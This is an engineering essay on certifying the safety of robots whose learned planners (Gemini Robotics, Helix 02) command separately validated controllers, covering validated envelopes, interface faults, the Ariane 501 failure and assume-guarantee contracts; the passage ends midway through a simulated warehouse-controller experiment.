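# Safety certification at the interface between learned planners and robot controllers

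## The two layers of a robot, and what a safety case must show

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language usually has two layers. The learned planner is a trained model that turns the instruction and camera images into a goal, the name of a skill, a point in space, or a short run of joint movements. The controller, made up of software and hardware, turns that output into motion. Engineers validate the controller separately. The interface is everything that passes between the two layers, including commands, timing, status reports and refusals.

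Safety certification means showing a certifier, customer or regulator that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industrial robots have gone through it for decades, mostly running programs that a person wrote in advance and that repeat the same motion. A learned planner generates its commands while the robot is running, and the people who train it are often not the people who built the controller. Each group has evidence about its own part, but the certifier needs to know whether the whole robot is safe.

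### One instruction, from words to motor current

Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 family of models in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik. Asked to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets it down. Two models can share a task like this. Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("embodied reasoning") plans the steps and talks to people. Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which maps images and language directly to robot actions.

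ER 2 produces only text, so it cannot move a joint itself. In the scheme from Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming*, the developer first declares each thing the robot can do as a function with a name, a description and a list of parameters. When ER 2 receives the instruction, it picks a function and fills in the parameters. For the watering can, it might first call "navigate" with "table" as the only parameter, then "run_instruction" with the sentence "pick up the watering can". The developer's own program receives each call, runs it on the robot and returns a short status. If the developer has marked the function as "blocking", the model waits for that status before choosing another action.

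ER 2 receives at most one image a second through this service. Images alone do not start a new round of reasoning, so Google suggests a "heartbeat", a small program that sends the newest frame every second with a text prompt to check whether the current step is going well, whether it is complete, and whether the robot has reached the overall goal. The lower layer gets a new instruction only when a step ends, and ER 2 can misjudge when that happens. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model sorts video frames into five bands of task progress with 57.4% accuracy and places key moments in a video with a mean error of 0.96 seconds.

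The VLA now receives the sentence "pick up the watering can", along with camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints. It outputs robot actions as numerical values, according to *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the family's smaller VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the previous generation, whose action model broke each instruction into segments of a few seconds' movement before it produced any numbers. According to the blog post *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026), Google has not disclosed how often Gemini Robotics 2 issues actions. For comparison, the first Gemini Robotics model, from 2025, needed about 250 milliseconds to get from a camera image to a "chunk" of several actions, and by playing out each chunk it kept up an effective 50 commands a second. The drawback of chunking is that the image is older by the time the robot carries out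 the later actions in a chunk.

Below the VLA come motion and balance control. Parada does not describe this part of Apollo 2, but Google DeepMind recommends that users of the smaller VLA leave collision-free motion planning, balance and force control to low-level controllers, and add safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The last piece of software before the motors is often very simple. In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, a learned policy outputs desired positions for 29 joints of a humanoid, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller takes over from there. In its usual form, such a controller computes a torque for each joint:

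τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the measured joint angle, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second acts like a damper. The motor drive then regulates the current, typically thousands of times a second, to produce that torque. The joint sensors send the new angle back up.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, publishes the rates that Google leaves out. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers, which the company calls Systems 2, 1 and 0.

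| Handover | Gemini Robotics 2 | Helix 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model to action model | Function calls in text; one image of the scene per second | Latent goals (lists of numbers); Figure says only that this layer is slow |
| Action model to motion and balance control | Numerical actions; rate undisclosed | Targets for every joint, 200 times a second |
| Motion and balance control to motor drives | Depends on the robot | Actuator commands, 1,000 times a second |

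*Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* reports that the slow layer in the first version of Helix runs at 7 to 9 cycles a second. For certification, the form of the layer's output matters more than its rate. An inspector can read a command such as "pick up the watering can" in a log and judge whether it was reasonable, but can't do the same with a latent goal, which has meaning only as input to the network trained to receive it.

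The bottom layer of Helix 02, System 0, is also unusual because it does a controller's job but is itself a neural network. Figure trained the 10-million-parameter network entirely in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The company's main demonstration is a four-minute video of a robot emptying and loading a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there is no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took.

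### Three places for the line

A robot's stack has a boundary between the learned part and the separately validated part. This boundary can be at the level of skills, waypoints or joints, and its level determines how much of the safety work the controller can do.

When the planner works through skill calls, the boundary between planner and controller sits at a high level of abstraction. Hansen and Xu show ER 2 fetching a snack with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, by calling Spot's own functions for navigation and arm movement. A controller that receives "go to the table" can set the route and speed, and it can reject a destination that is not on its map. The list of skills is finite, so its maker can test each one across the permitted range of parameters. The planner still selects which skill to use, on which object and in what order, and those choices can hurt someone even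 when every skill works perfectly.

Waypoints set the boundary between planner and controller lower. An ER model can return a labelled point on the camera image as a pair of coordinates between 0 and 1000, and Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* says developers can pass this output directly to a robot's programming interface. The controller then works out the joint angles, checks reach and joint limits, and plans a path around the obstacles on its map. It no longer receives the purpose of the motion. A point on the watering can and a point on the hand of the person holding it both reach the controller as the same kind of number pair.

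Most VLAs work at an even lower level. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists hand or gripper velocities, joint torques, small changes of pose, and chunks of such actions among their outputs. A controller that receives a new joint target every five milliseconds can clip a target outside the joint's range, cap speed and torque, and stop the arm on contact. It cannot plan a path around the shelf, because it never receives the destination. It can do even less with torque commands, because a torque well within its limit can move the arm almost anywhere if held for long enough.

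Route planning and collision avoidance move into the learned model first, and balance may follow, while the controller remains responsible for limits and stops. There is a good engineering reason for this, since lifting an object shifts a humanoid's balance and every step changes what it can reach. The robotics company Figure argues that separate controllers for walking and handling, joined by handoffs, are slow and brittle. That may well be right about performance, but safety becomes harder to demonstrate because each job that moves into the model leaves the part of the machine that engineers know how to verify.

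Real robots complicate this division in two ways. When ER 2 directs a VLA, the interface between them is in plain language, but both are learned, so the boundary that matters for separate validation lies below the VLA. Helix 02's System 0 functions as a controller but is itself a learned model. It seems sensible to classify it by the evidence behind it, which would put nearly all of Helix 02 above the boundary.

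### The vocabulary of safety evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Suppose a company wants a humanoid to tidy a storeroom where staff walk about. Its claim might be that the robot, carrying at most 10 kilograms and moving at a slow walk, exposes the staff to an acceptably low risk of injury from collisions. The argument is that the collisions identified are the ones that can happen in the room, that a protective stop prevents or softens each of them, and that the stop is quick and reliable enough. The evidence includes the hazard analysis, measured stopping distances and calculated failure rates. The claim would change if the robot carried a heavier load or worked in a different room.

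The protective stop in that example is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would raise the risk of harm, and so is a speed limit. The machinery standard ISO 13849 grades how reliably a control system performs a safety function, using performance levels from a to e. Level d corresponds to an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level e to less than one per ten million. The whole chain must meet the level, from the sensor that detects a person to the circuit that stops the motors.

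A learned model can behave like a safety function without having a performance level. Parada reports that ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, but does not give a performance level for this function. The delay between images is another reason not to rely on it alone. At one image a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, covers 1.6 metres between two images. A laser scanner wired to a safety controller reacts in a fraction of that time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card, rules out safety-critical applications.

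The validated envelope of a controller is the set of commands, states and conditions for which someone has shown that the controller behaves as specified. Payload limits are a simple example. One test item in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the model a robot's limits in words (10 kilograms per arm, both arms for anything between 10 and 20, nothing heavier), and the model must then point to the objects the robot may lift. Here the boundary of the envelope is a sentence in the planner's prompt, and whether the robot stays inside it depends on how well the model estimates weight from a picture.

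The integrator combines the planner, controller and robot into the system that people use. It may be a large robotics firm or a small team with access to a model over the internet. Google tells developers that they are responsible for a safe environment around the robot. In its sample code, the function that should move the robot is a placeholder that prints the requested action and always returns "success". The developer has to replace it, so in this arrangement the integrator writes a good part of the interface.

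### Why the controller can be verified and the planner cannot

The PD controller above fits on one line, and engineers know what it is for. Take a rigid arm with its weight compensated, a target that stays still, and motors strong enough to supply the torque. Add the arm's kinetic energy to the energy stored in the virtual springs and call the sum V. Its rate of change works out as

dV/dt = −q̇ᵀ K_d q̇

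which is negative whenever the arm moves. The energy can only fall, and the arm comes to rest at its target. This is a proof for every starting position at once, which no amount of testing could give. Its conditions also mark out part of the validated envelope. A planner that keeps moving the target, or asks for more torque than the motors have, has left the case that the proof covers.

Proofs cover the design, so engineers use fault tests to cover broken parts. They make a finite, though sometimes long, list of the ways each component can fail, then cut a sensor wire or freeze a processor and check that the robot stops within the required time. Most controllers are far longer than one line, and a proof of all 109,504 lines of the code that Figure retired is unrealistic. But engineers can write down the required behaviour of each module and test against it.

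For a large learned model that document does not exist. Most VLAs learn by imitating human demonstrations, and Li and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = −E [ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) ]

The term π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the demonstrator's action a_t, given the observations so far and the instruction l. Training makes the demonstrators' actions likely on average across the recorded examples. The formula contains no requirements about people or about rooms that no demonstrator entered. A complete specification would have to define the right action for every possible camera image and instruction, which would make the learned model largely unnecessary.

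A partial specification such as "never command a joint beyond its range" is easy to state, and a separate program can enforce it. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, but the methods do not scale to models with billions of parameters. System 0 falls somewhere in between. It takes in joint states and body motion, and no images or language. An engineer could specify its task of following targets without falling over, but proving that it meets the specification would be hard.

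For the planner, developers can supply mostly statistics from trials. In long tasks on two types of two-armed robot, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports failures in 22% of sub-tasks: 9% from wrong plans or instructions, 4% from ending a sub-task too early or too late, and 9% from the action model failing to carry out its instructions. When the team used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner instead, the total rose to 44.5%. Most of the increase came from bad plans, but the action model's own failures also rose, from 9% to 13%. Some of that rise may be chance, but a worse planner may also give instructions that are harder to carry out. If so, the original 9% depended on the planner as well as the action model.

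The controller's maker can offer proofs and fault tests for commands inside an envelope, and the planner's developer can offer success rates for the tasks and robots it has tried. The integrator has to make a claim about one robot working in one storeroom with people in it. Who must show what for the two sets of evidence to support that claim?

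## How two sound validations leave the whole system unproven

The controller's proofs and the planner's trial results are both conditional, and in each case the condition concerns the other layer. Written out, they have this form:

- Controller: if the commands and state estimates lie in a set E, the motion is safe.
- Planner: if the robot carries out commands as intended, tasks usually succeed and the robot keeps to its rules.

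A state estimate is the robot's calculation of where it is, how it is moving and what is around it. The set E is the validated envelope.

Neither statement shows that its own "if" part is true. To conclude that the storeroom humanoid is safe, the integrator also needs to know that the planner and sensors keep the controller's inputs inside E, and that the controller carries out commands the way it did in the planner's trials. Even if both suppliers did their own work perfectly, the controller's maker can't establish the first because it has never seen the planner, and the planner's developer can't establish the second for a robot it hasn't tried.

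Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the general rule for moving a guarantee from paper to a real machine:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, a model m, together with design-time material x such as training data, satisfies an abstract guarantee Ĝ. On the right, a real system w in its environment e satisfies the corresponding real-world guarantee G. The assumption A connects the two and must hold for the whole configuration u, which combines m, x, w and e. Proofs and laboratory trials establish the first bracket, but someone still has to establish the second.

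Suppose a controller has less than one dangerous failure per million hours while its inputs stay in E, as performance level d would require of its safety functions, and the planner sends it a command outside E once per thousand hours. Most of those commands may be harmless, but without evidence about what follows them, the integrator can't claim better than roughly one dangerous event per thousand hours. Raising the controller to level e would reduce that rate by less than 0.1%.

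The two missing facts also depend on each other. A learned planner is most reliable in situations that resemble its training data, and the robot stays in such situations only if the controller moves it roughly as commanded. But the controller can follow the planner's commands accurately only while they stay inside E. Interface contracts are one way to break this circular dependence.

### Five kinds of interface fault

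The planner can send a command outside the range for which the controller was validated. Suppose the controller's maker measured an arm's stopping distances with loads of up to 10 kilograms, and the planner, working from a picture, has the arm pick up a 14-kilogram box. With the extra mass, the arm travels further before stopping than it did in any of the tests. Controllers can usually catch a command that exceeds a limit they can check before moving, such as a limit on joint targets. Weight is harder to check because the arm has to start lifting the box before its sensors can register the load.

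A command can also be dangerous in context even when it lies inside the envelope. Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment*, part of the manual for the company's robot arms, describes a safety setting that limits the tool's orientation so that its sharp edges face away from the operator. This works well for a fixed tool because the integrator knows where the blade is. If a planner picks up a pair of scissors from a bench, the setting still limits the gripper's angle, but the direction of the blades now depends on how the gripper grasped them, so the controller could accept every command while the blades point at someone's face.

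Both layers may rely on the same wrong state estimate. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot told to "move to the target pallet". Its map is out of date, or a pallet is hidden from its sensors, and the planner proposes a shortcut through an aisle that looks clear. A check on the instruction finds nothing malicious. The controller may also accept the speed command if it treats the map as valid input. Testing whether the inputs lie in E doesn't help, since the test uses the same wrong values. The paper calls this a silent failure because the software keeps running and raises no alarm.

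The planner's behaviour can break an assumption that perception or localisation (working out where the robot is) depends on. The last flight of Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter, is a well-documented example, although people planned its flights. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* explains that the helicopter tracked its motion with a downward-facing camera, using a system designed for flat, pebbly ground. The system was more than adequate for the first five flights, but flight 72, in January 2024, crossed steep sand ripples with few visible features. According to NASA, the onboard control system adjusts its inputs 500 times a second in response to estimated motion, so an error in estimated velocity quickly affects the flight. The helicopter also had to land within a small range of vertical and horizontal speeds. Håvard Grip, its first pilot,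 told SpaceNews that the root cause was degraded navigation over bland terrain, possibly combined with steep slopes. The investigators consider this the most likely explanation but have not ruled out others. A humanoid could create a similar problem indoors by carrying a large box in front of its cameras.

The last kind of fault occurs when the controller refuses a command, changes it or stops, and the planner receives no report. Google's sample code, which returns "success" whatever happens, would produce this fault if an integrator left that line in. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured a version of it on a real arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They placed an obstacle on the direct path to the goal and added a safety filter, a program that alters each command as little as necessary to keep the robot's hand clear of the obstacle. The learned model received camera images and joint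 readings, but no notice that the filter had altered a command.

Without the filter, the VLA π0.5 closed a drawer in 9 of 20 runs and hit the obstacle in all 20. Adding the filter eliminated the collisions, but the model then closed the drawer in only 1 of 20 runs. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter pushing the arm into positions that the training demonstrations did not cover. The drop was smaller for a second model, GR00T N1.5, which went from 14 successes to 8 on the drawer. On another task, putting a sponge in a basket, its successes rose from 7 to 8, a difference well within chance.

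The remedy in these experiments was to train the planner differently. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on the same number of demonstrations but with more varied routes to the goal, and it closed the drawer in 15 of 20 runs with the filter on. Demonstrations that steered around obstacles raised this to 18. Without the filter, models trained in these two ways still collided in 20% and 35% of runs on the sponge task, so the training did not replace the filter. For an integrator, a success rate measured without a filter may be useless once somebody installs one. Failing to close a drawer is harmless, but the same failure could matter more if the robot were holding a pan of hot oil.

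### A stopping distance of 0.95 metres in 0.8 metres of space

Or attaches a calculation to the warehouse example. A robot moving at speed v needs a clear distance of

d_stop = vτ + v² / (2a) + d_margin

where τ is the delay between sensing and braking, a is the braking deceleration and d_margin is an added safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the terms are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20. The total is 0.95 metres. Now something blocks part of the sensor's view and the reliable clearance, meaning the estimated free distance minus its uncertainty, drops to 0.8 metres. The robot should slow down or stop, however sensible its route looks.

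The robot in this example would not necessarily hit anything. It travels 0.75 metres during the delay and braking, so if every number is exactly right it stops 5 centimetres short. An extra 50 milliseconds of delay would add 6 centimetres and cause a collision. A small correction, slowing to about 1.04 metres per second, reduces the required distance to 0.8 metres. A controller could easily make that change if it received the 0.8-metre figure. If the map shows three metres of open floor, the same formula allows 1.2 metres per second.

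The numbers in the formula come from different sources. The planner proposes the speed, and the sensors and computers both contribute to the delay. The robot's maker can measure the braking, but only for particular loads and floors. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| Or's figures | 0.95 m |
| A heavier load cuts braking to 1.2 m/s² | 1.10 m |
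| The delay is one second, the gap between images in Google's streaming service | 1.85 m |
| The obstacle is a person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s | 2.55 m |

The last figure is so large because the robot takes a full second to stop, and the person covers 1.6 metres in that time.

Or also argues that a model's high confidence in an action does not certify that the action is safe. A model trained to imitate demonstrators still gives driving forward a high probability when the hidden pallet is missing from its observations. The review recommends a separate layer that authorises each action before the robot carries it out. That recommendation deserves some caution because Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16 and published the review under the company's name, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

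### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried no learned model, but its loss is probably the clearest documented case of a component that passed its own validation and then failed in a new system. The following account comes from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 had two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, which measured its orientation and motion. The main computer used these data to steer the engine nozzles. Engineers had taken the unit almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well. Its software included a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The team had used this feature once,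 in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. An earlier analysis had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below its 80% target. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three small enough. This was true on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and at 36.7 seconds the value overflowed in the standby unit. The active unit, running the same software, failed about 0.05 seconds later.

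The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults and a healthy spare is ready to take over. Here both units had healthy hardware, and both shut down. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer read it as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

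For the reference unit, E was in effect the set of Ariane 4 trajectories. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody compared that trajectory with E. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond Ariane 5's expected demands, but never with the new rocket's flight profile. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The project had dropped a plan to include the real units in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified at equipment level. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the reasons for this decision as technically valid, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

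The board proposed, among other remedies, a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device, stating the operating restrictions that follow from how engineers built it. For a robot controller, this would amount to publishing E.

A written E would probably have saved Ariane 501, because a rocket has a planned trajectory that an engineer could have compared with the limit. The comparison is harder with a learned planner, because its commands depend on instructions and scenes that nobody has listed, and the integrator can't check them in advance.

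### How often researchers state the conditions

The Ariane partners had discussed their assumption but then buried it in a mass of documents. Published research has a related problem. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 that offered some kind of guarantee for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a machine's physical behaviour. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions behind them, and gave each assumption one or more subject labels.

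Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, 19.0% external constraints such as the environment and other agents, and 18.7% physical matters such as motor limits and starting positions. Only 8.5% fell under "interface and estimation", which in this survey means sensing and perception. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27%. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind claims about feasibility or performance. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout. The survey has no separate label for assumptions about which commands a controller accepts from a planner, so it can't show how often authors state them.

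In one of the survey's better examples, Yang and Ozay prove that a controller is safe if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A simple counter could check this condition while the machine is running.

The percentages are weak evidence about industry, because they describe academic papers and not deployed machines. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin point out that page limits may explain some omissions, and that they may have counted assumptions about sensing under their broad "abstraction" label. Their search also favoured work on modelling and verification. Still, the main purpose of these papers is to offer a guarantee, so one would expect them to state conditions more carefully than an ordinary product manual does.

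### What planner developers and robot makers disclaim

Google DeepMind's model cards from July 2026 contain two kinds of limit. The card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 restricts use by banning safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and any area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, the ban covers almost any robot strong enough to be useful near people.

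The card for the smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, omits that clause and instead limits the scope of the evidence. Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control fall outside that scope. An integrator who put this model on the storeroom humanoid would have no safety evidence from the developer about walking.

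Besides low-level controllers and hardware safety mechanisms, the On-Device card recommends an embodied reasoning model for "high-level semantic safety". The obvious candidate is ER 2, but its own card bars it from safety-critical applications. An integrator can follow both cards by adding ER 2 as an extra check and claiming no credit for it in the safety case. But the safety case then has to address semantic hazards some other way, and the controllers and hardware mechanisms Google also recommends are not designed for them.

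Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a web page about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack of them can still prevent accidents to the extent that the holes are in different places. In Or's warehouse, the planner and controller use the same stale map, so they have a hole in the same place, and another layer that reads this map would not close it. On the same page, Google DeepMind describes its feature for stopping when a person approaches as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and says it has not tested the models on every make of robot.

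Like Google, robot makers leave the safety of the complete application to someone else. Universal Robots calls its arm "partly completed machinery" because safety depends on the tool, nearby obstacles and other machines. The integrator must assess the risks before switching on the application for the first time. Universal Robots' *Integration and Responsibility* also requires the integrator to choose the correct safety settings and validate the installation. The company requires a risk assessment for its AI Accelerator, an add-on for developing AI applications on its arms, even if the application never leaves the laboratory. Two South Korean manufacturers take a similar position. Rainbow Robotics' *Liability Limitations* assigns the risk assessment of the final system to its operator or installer, and Hyundai Robotics' *Validity and responsibilities* assigns it to the suppliers and users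 of the integrated system. These statements may not fully settle anyone's legal duties.

The arm's maker gives the integrator much more usable material than the planner's developer does. Universal Robots lets the integrator set a maximum stopping distance, which the safety controller monitors continuously, adjusting the arm's speed to stay within it. Google DeepMind's model cards list excluded uses and point to test results, but they set no numerical bound on what the models may command. Even the stopping-distance setting doesn't ensure that the arm stops in time. If the integrator sets it to 0.3 metres, the arm should travel no more than 0.3 metres after a stop signal, but someone else has to ensure that the signal comes while there is still at least that much free space.

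Universal Robots also tells integrators to consider every task in the lifetime of the application and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An integrator can list every task for an arm that runs a fixed program, but not for a robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction. In the second case, the integrator can restrict the robot to a fixed menu of skills, or base the assessment on limits that every command must meet, whatever the task.

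## Interface contracts: what each layer assumes and guarantees

An interface contract is a checkable statement of what a layer assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees while those assumptions hold. A motor drive's datasheet is an informal contract, typically giving a range of supply voltages and temperatures and the torque available within that range. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents software that calculates with contracts. The software can combine the contracts of two parts to find what they guarantee together, or start from the contract of a whole system and find what a missing part would have to do, which on a robot with a certified controller is the learned planner.

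### The algebra of contracts

Contract theory describes everything in terms of runs. A run is a complete record of one episode, with every command, position and sensor reading at every moment. A contract is a pair

C = (A, G)

where A is the set of runs in which the assumption holds and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. If M is the set of all runs that a component can produce, the component meets the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G. In words, every run that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. For a controller, A contains the runs in which all inputs stay inside the validated envelope E.

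Saturation adds to the guarantee every run in which the assumption fails:

G becomes G ∪ ¬A

The guarantee is now "if A, then G". Saturation doesn't change which components meet the contract, but it shortens the formulas for combining contracts, so the rest of this section uses saturated contracts. It also makes explicit that a controller can meet its contract while the robot does something terrible, if the controller first received a command outside E.

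Refinement tells an engineer when one contract can stand in for another:

C₁ ≼ C₂ exactly when A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

One component can replace another if it works wherever the other's contract applies and guarantees at least as much. For example, a controller that follows a path to within 5 centimetres with loads up to 14 kilograms can replace one that manages 10 centimetres with loads up to 10 kilograms. Adding an assumption therefore weakens a requirement. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) points out that this is easy to get wrong in SysML v2, a modelling language in which engineers record requirements. An engineer can "specialise" a requirement there by adding assumptions, which looks like adding detail but may make the new requirement cover fewer situations than the old one.

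Composition gives the contract of two parts working together:

C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system meets both guarantees. Its environment must satisfy both assumptions, except for what one component already guarantees to the other. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) expresses this exception.

Composing two contracts can reveal an assumption found in neither. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) shows this with a braking example that uses mostly illustrative numbers. A supervisor chooses a car's speed from its distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle carries out the command. In clear traffic, the supervisor may command a speed in metres per second between a tenth and a fifth of the distance in metres, so an obstacle 16 metres away allows a command of 1.6 metres per second. But the vehicle assumes that any command to keep moving is at least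 2 metres per second. The composed contract therefore gains the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever traffic counts as clear. Obstacles on real roads can be 16 metres away, so an engineer would still have to change either the supervisor or the vehicle.

### What a planner above a certified controller must guarantee

The quotient is the weakest requirement on a missing part that still makes the whole system meet its specification. For a system contract C_sys and a controller contract C_con, it is

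C_sys / C_con = (A_sys ∩ G_con, (G_sys ∩ A_con) ∪ ¬(A_sys ∩ G_con))

The planner may assume that the environment matches the system's specification and that the controller meets its contract. It must then achieve the system's goal, G_sys, and satisfy every assumption the controller makes, A_con. People writing a specification by hand normally include the goal but are more likely to forget the controller's assumptions.

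"Weakest" has an exact meaning here:

C_con ⊗ C ≼ C_sys exactly when C ≼ C_sys / C_con

Any requirement C that makes the whole system work refines the quotient, so the quotient leaves the planner's developer as much freedom as possible. A looser requirement would allow a run in which the system misses its goal or the controller receives inputs it was never validated for.

Take the storeroom humanoid again. Suppose it must keep 0.40 metres away from shelves and other fixed obstacles. Its controller keeps it within 0.10 metres of the planned path, provided that the planner commands at most 0.5 metres per second, turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second, and gives it no load above 10 kilograms. The quotient's goal is a true clearance of 0.40 metres, but the planner has no control over where the robot ends up within the 0.10-metre band. The worst case is

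true clearance ≥ planned clearance − 0.10 m

so the planner needs a planned clearance of at least 0.50 metres, as well as all three limits on speed, turning and load. The limits matter as much as the clearance. If the planner leaves 0.60 metres but commands a turn at 2 radians per second, the 0.10-metre figure no longer applies and nobody knows how close the robot will come. Here the controller's maker has to supply that figure, by calculation or measurement.

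Narter and colleagues derive a requirement of the same form for their supervisor. Their vehicle follows speed commands to within 0.5 metres per second. If an obstacle is d metres away and the vehicle's next speed must be at most d − 1 metres per second, the supervisor must command at most d − 1.5. The computed quotient also includes the vehicle's own limits on commands.

The quotient also helps with the circular dependence between the layers. The planner may assume only that the robot stays within 0.10 metres of the path if the commands stay within the limits. A command to turn at 2 radians per second exceeds those limits, so the assumption still holds when poor tracking follows, and the run counts as the planner's failure. Damera and colleagues check a run one control step at a time and count a failure against a part only if that part's assumptions had held at every step so far, so in practice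 they look for whatever failed first.

Circular contracts, in which each layer's assumptions depend on the other's output, remain difficult to compute. A planner trained on accurate arms might create this circularity if it needs its own contract, which assumes that the robot follows commands closely. Pacti then returns an error instead of a composed contract. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) report that designing contracts for circular systems is much harder than using given ones, and that they found little work on how to do it.

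### A warehouse robot and a crossing worker

In a preprint, Damera and colleagues tried the quotient on a warehouse robot, with all trials run in simulation. They specified the local controller, which turns a planned path into speed and turning commands, and kept everything around it fixed. This reverses the roles in the storeroom example, but the algebra is the same whichever part is missing.

The robot had to drive a 12-metre route and stop at a dock within 90 seconds, without exceeding 0.5 metres per second. A worker crossed the route, timed to meet the robot if it never gave way. The robot had to keep at least 0.40 metres between its body and the worker's. Three fixed parts came with contracts, and each contract included an assumption about how fast the controller turns the robot.

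| Fixed part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turning at most 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | Observations at most 0.40 s old; distance to the person overstated by at most 0.30 m |
| Localisation | Turning at most 1.0 rad/s in the 2 s before a stop | At rest, position within 0.05 m and heading within 0.03 rad |
| Drive | Turning at most 1.0 rad/s | Robot moves at most 0.02 m further than its commanded speed implies |

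Perception needs the turning limit because the camera image and the laser scan stop lining up when the robot turns quickly.

The controller never sees the true clearance. It receives a reported clearance, which is slightly old and may be too large, so the researchers turned the quotient into a stricter requirement on quantities that the controller does receive:

reported clearance ≥ 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.02 + v(age + gap) + 1.5(age + gap)

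The first two numbers are the required clearance and the perception error. The two terms of 0.02 are tolerances for the movement of the robot and the worker. The robot's speed is v, the age is how old the observation is, and the gap is the time until the next control step. The figure of 1.5 metres per second is the fastest that any part of the worker's body is assumed to approach. At 0.5 metres per second, with an observation 0.40 seconds old and a step of 0.05 seconds, the sum is

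0.74 + 0.225 + 0.675 = 1.64 m

The requested clearance makes up less than a quarter of this. Slowing down doesn't help much, because even a stationary robot needs 1.415 metres. The worker keeps walking, so the robot has to stop early enough for them to pass well in front of it.

A language model with 27 billion parameters attempted the job under three briefs. The first was the derived requirement, including the margin above and the turning limits. The second was a "mission-only" requirement, which treated every report as exact and current and asked for a reported clearance of 0.40 metres. The third was a plain-language description that included all the neighbours' limits and errors but left the model to work out the margin. Under each brief, the model first tried to write a whole controller, then a "governor" that adjusts the commands of an existing route follower. None of its code passed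 the tests, even with six rounds per attempt. The model then chose from a menu of 384 ready-made governors.

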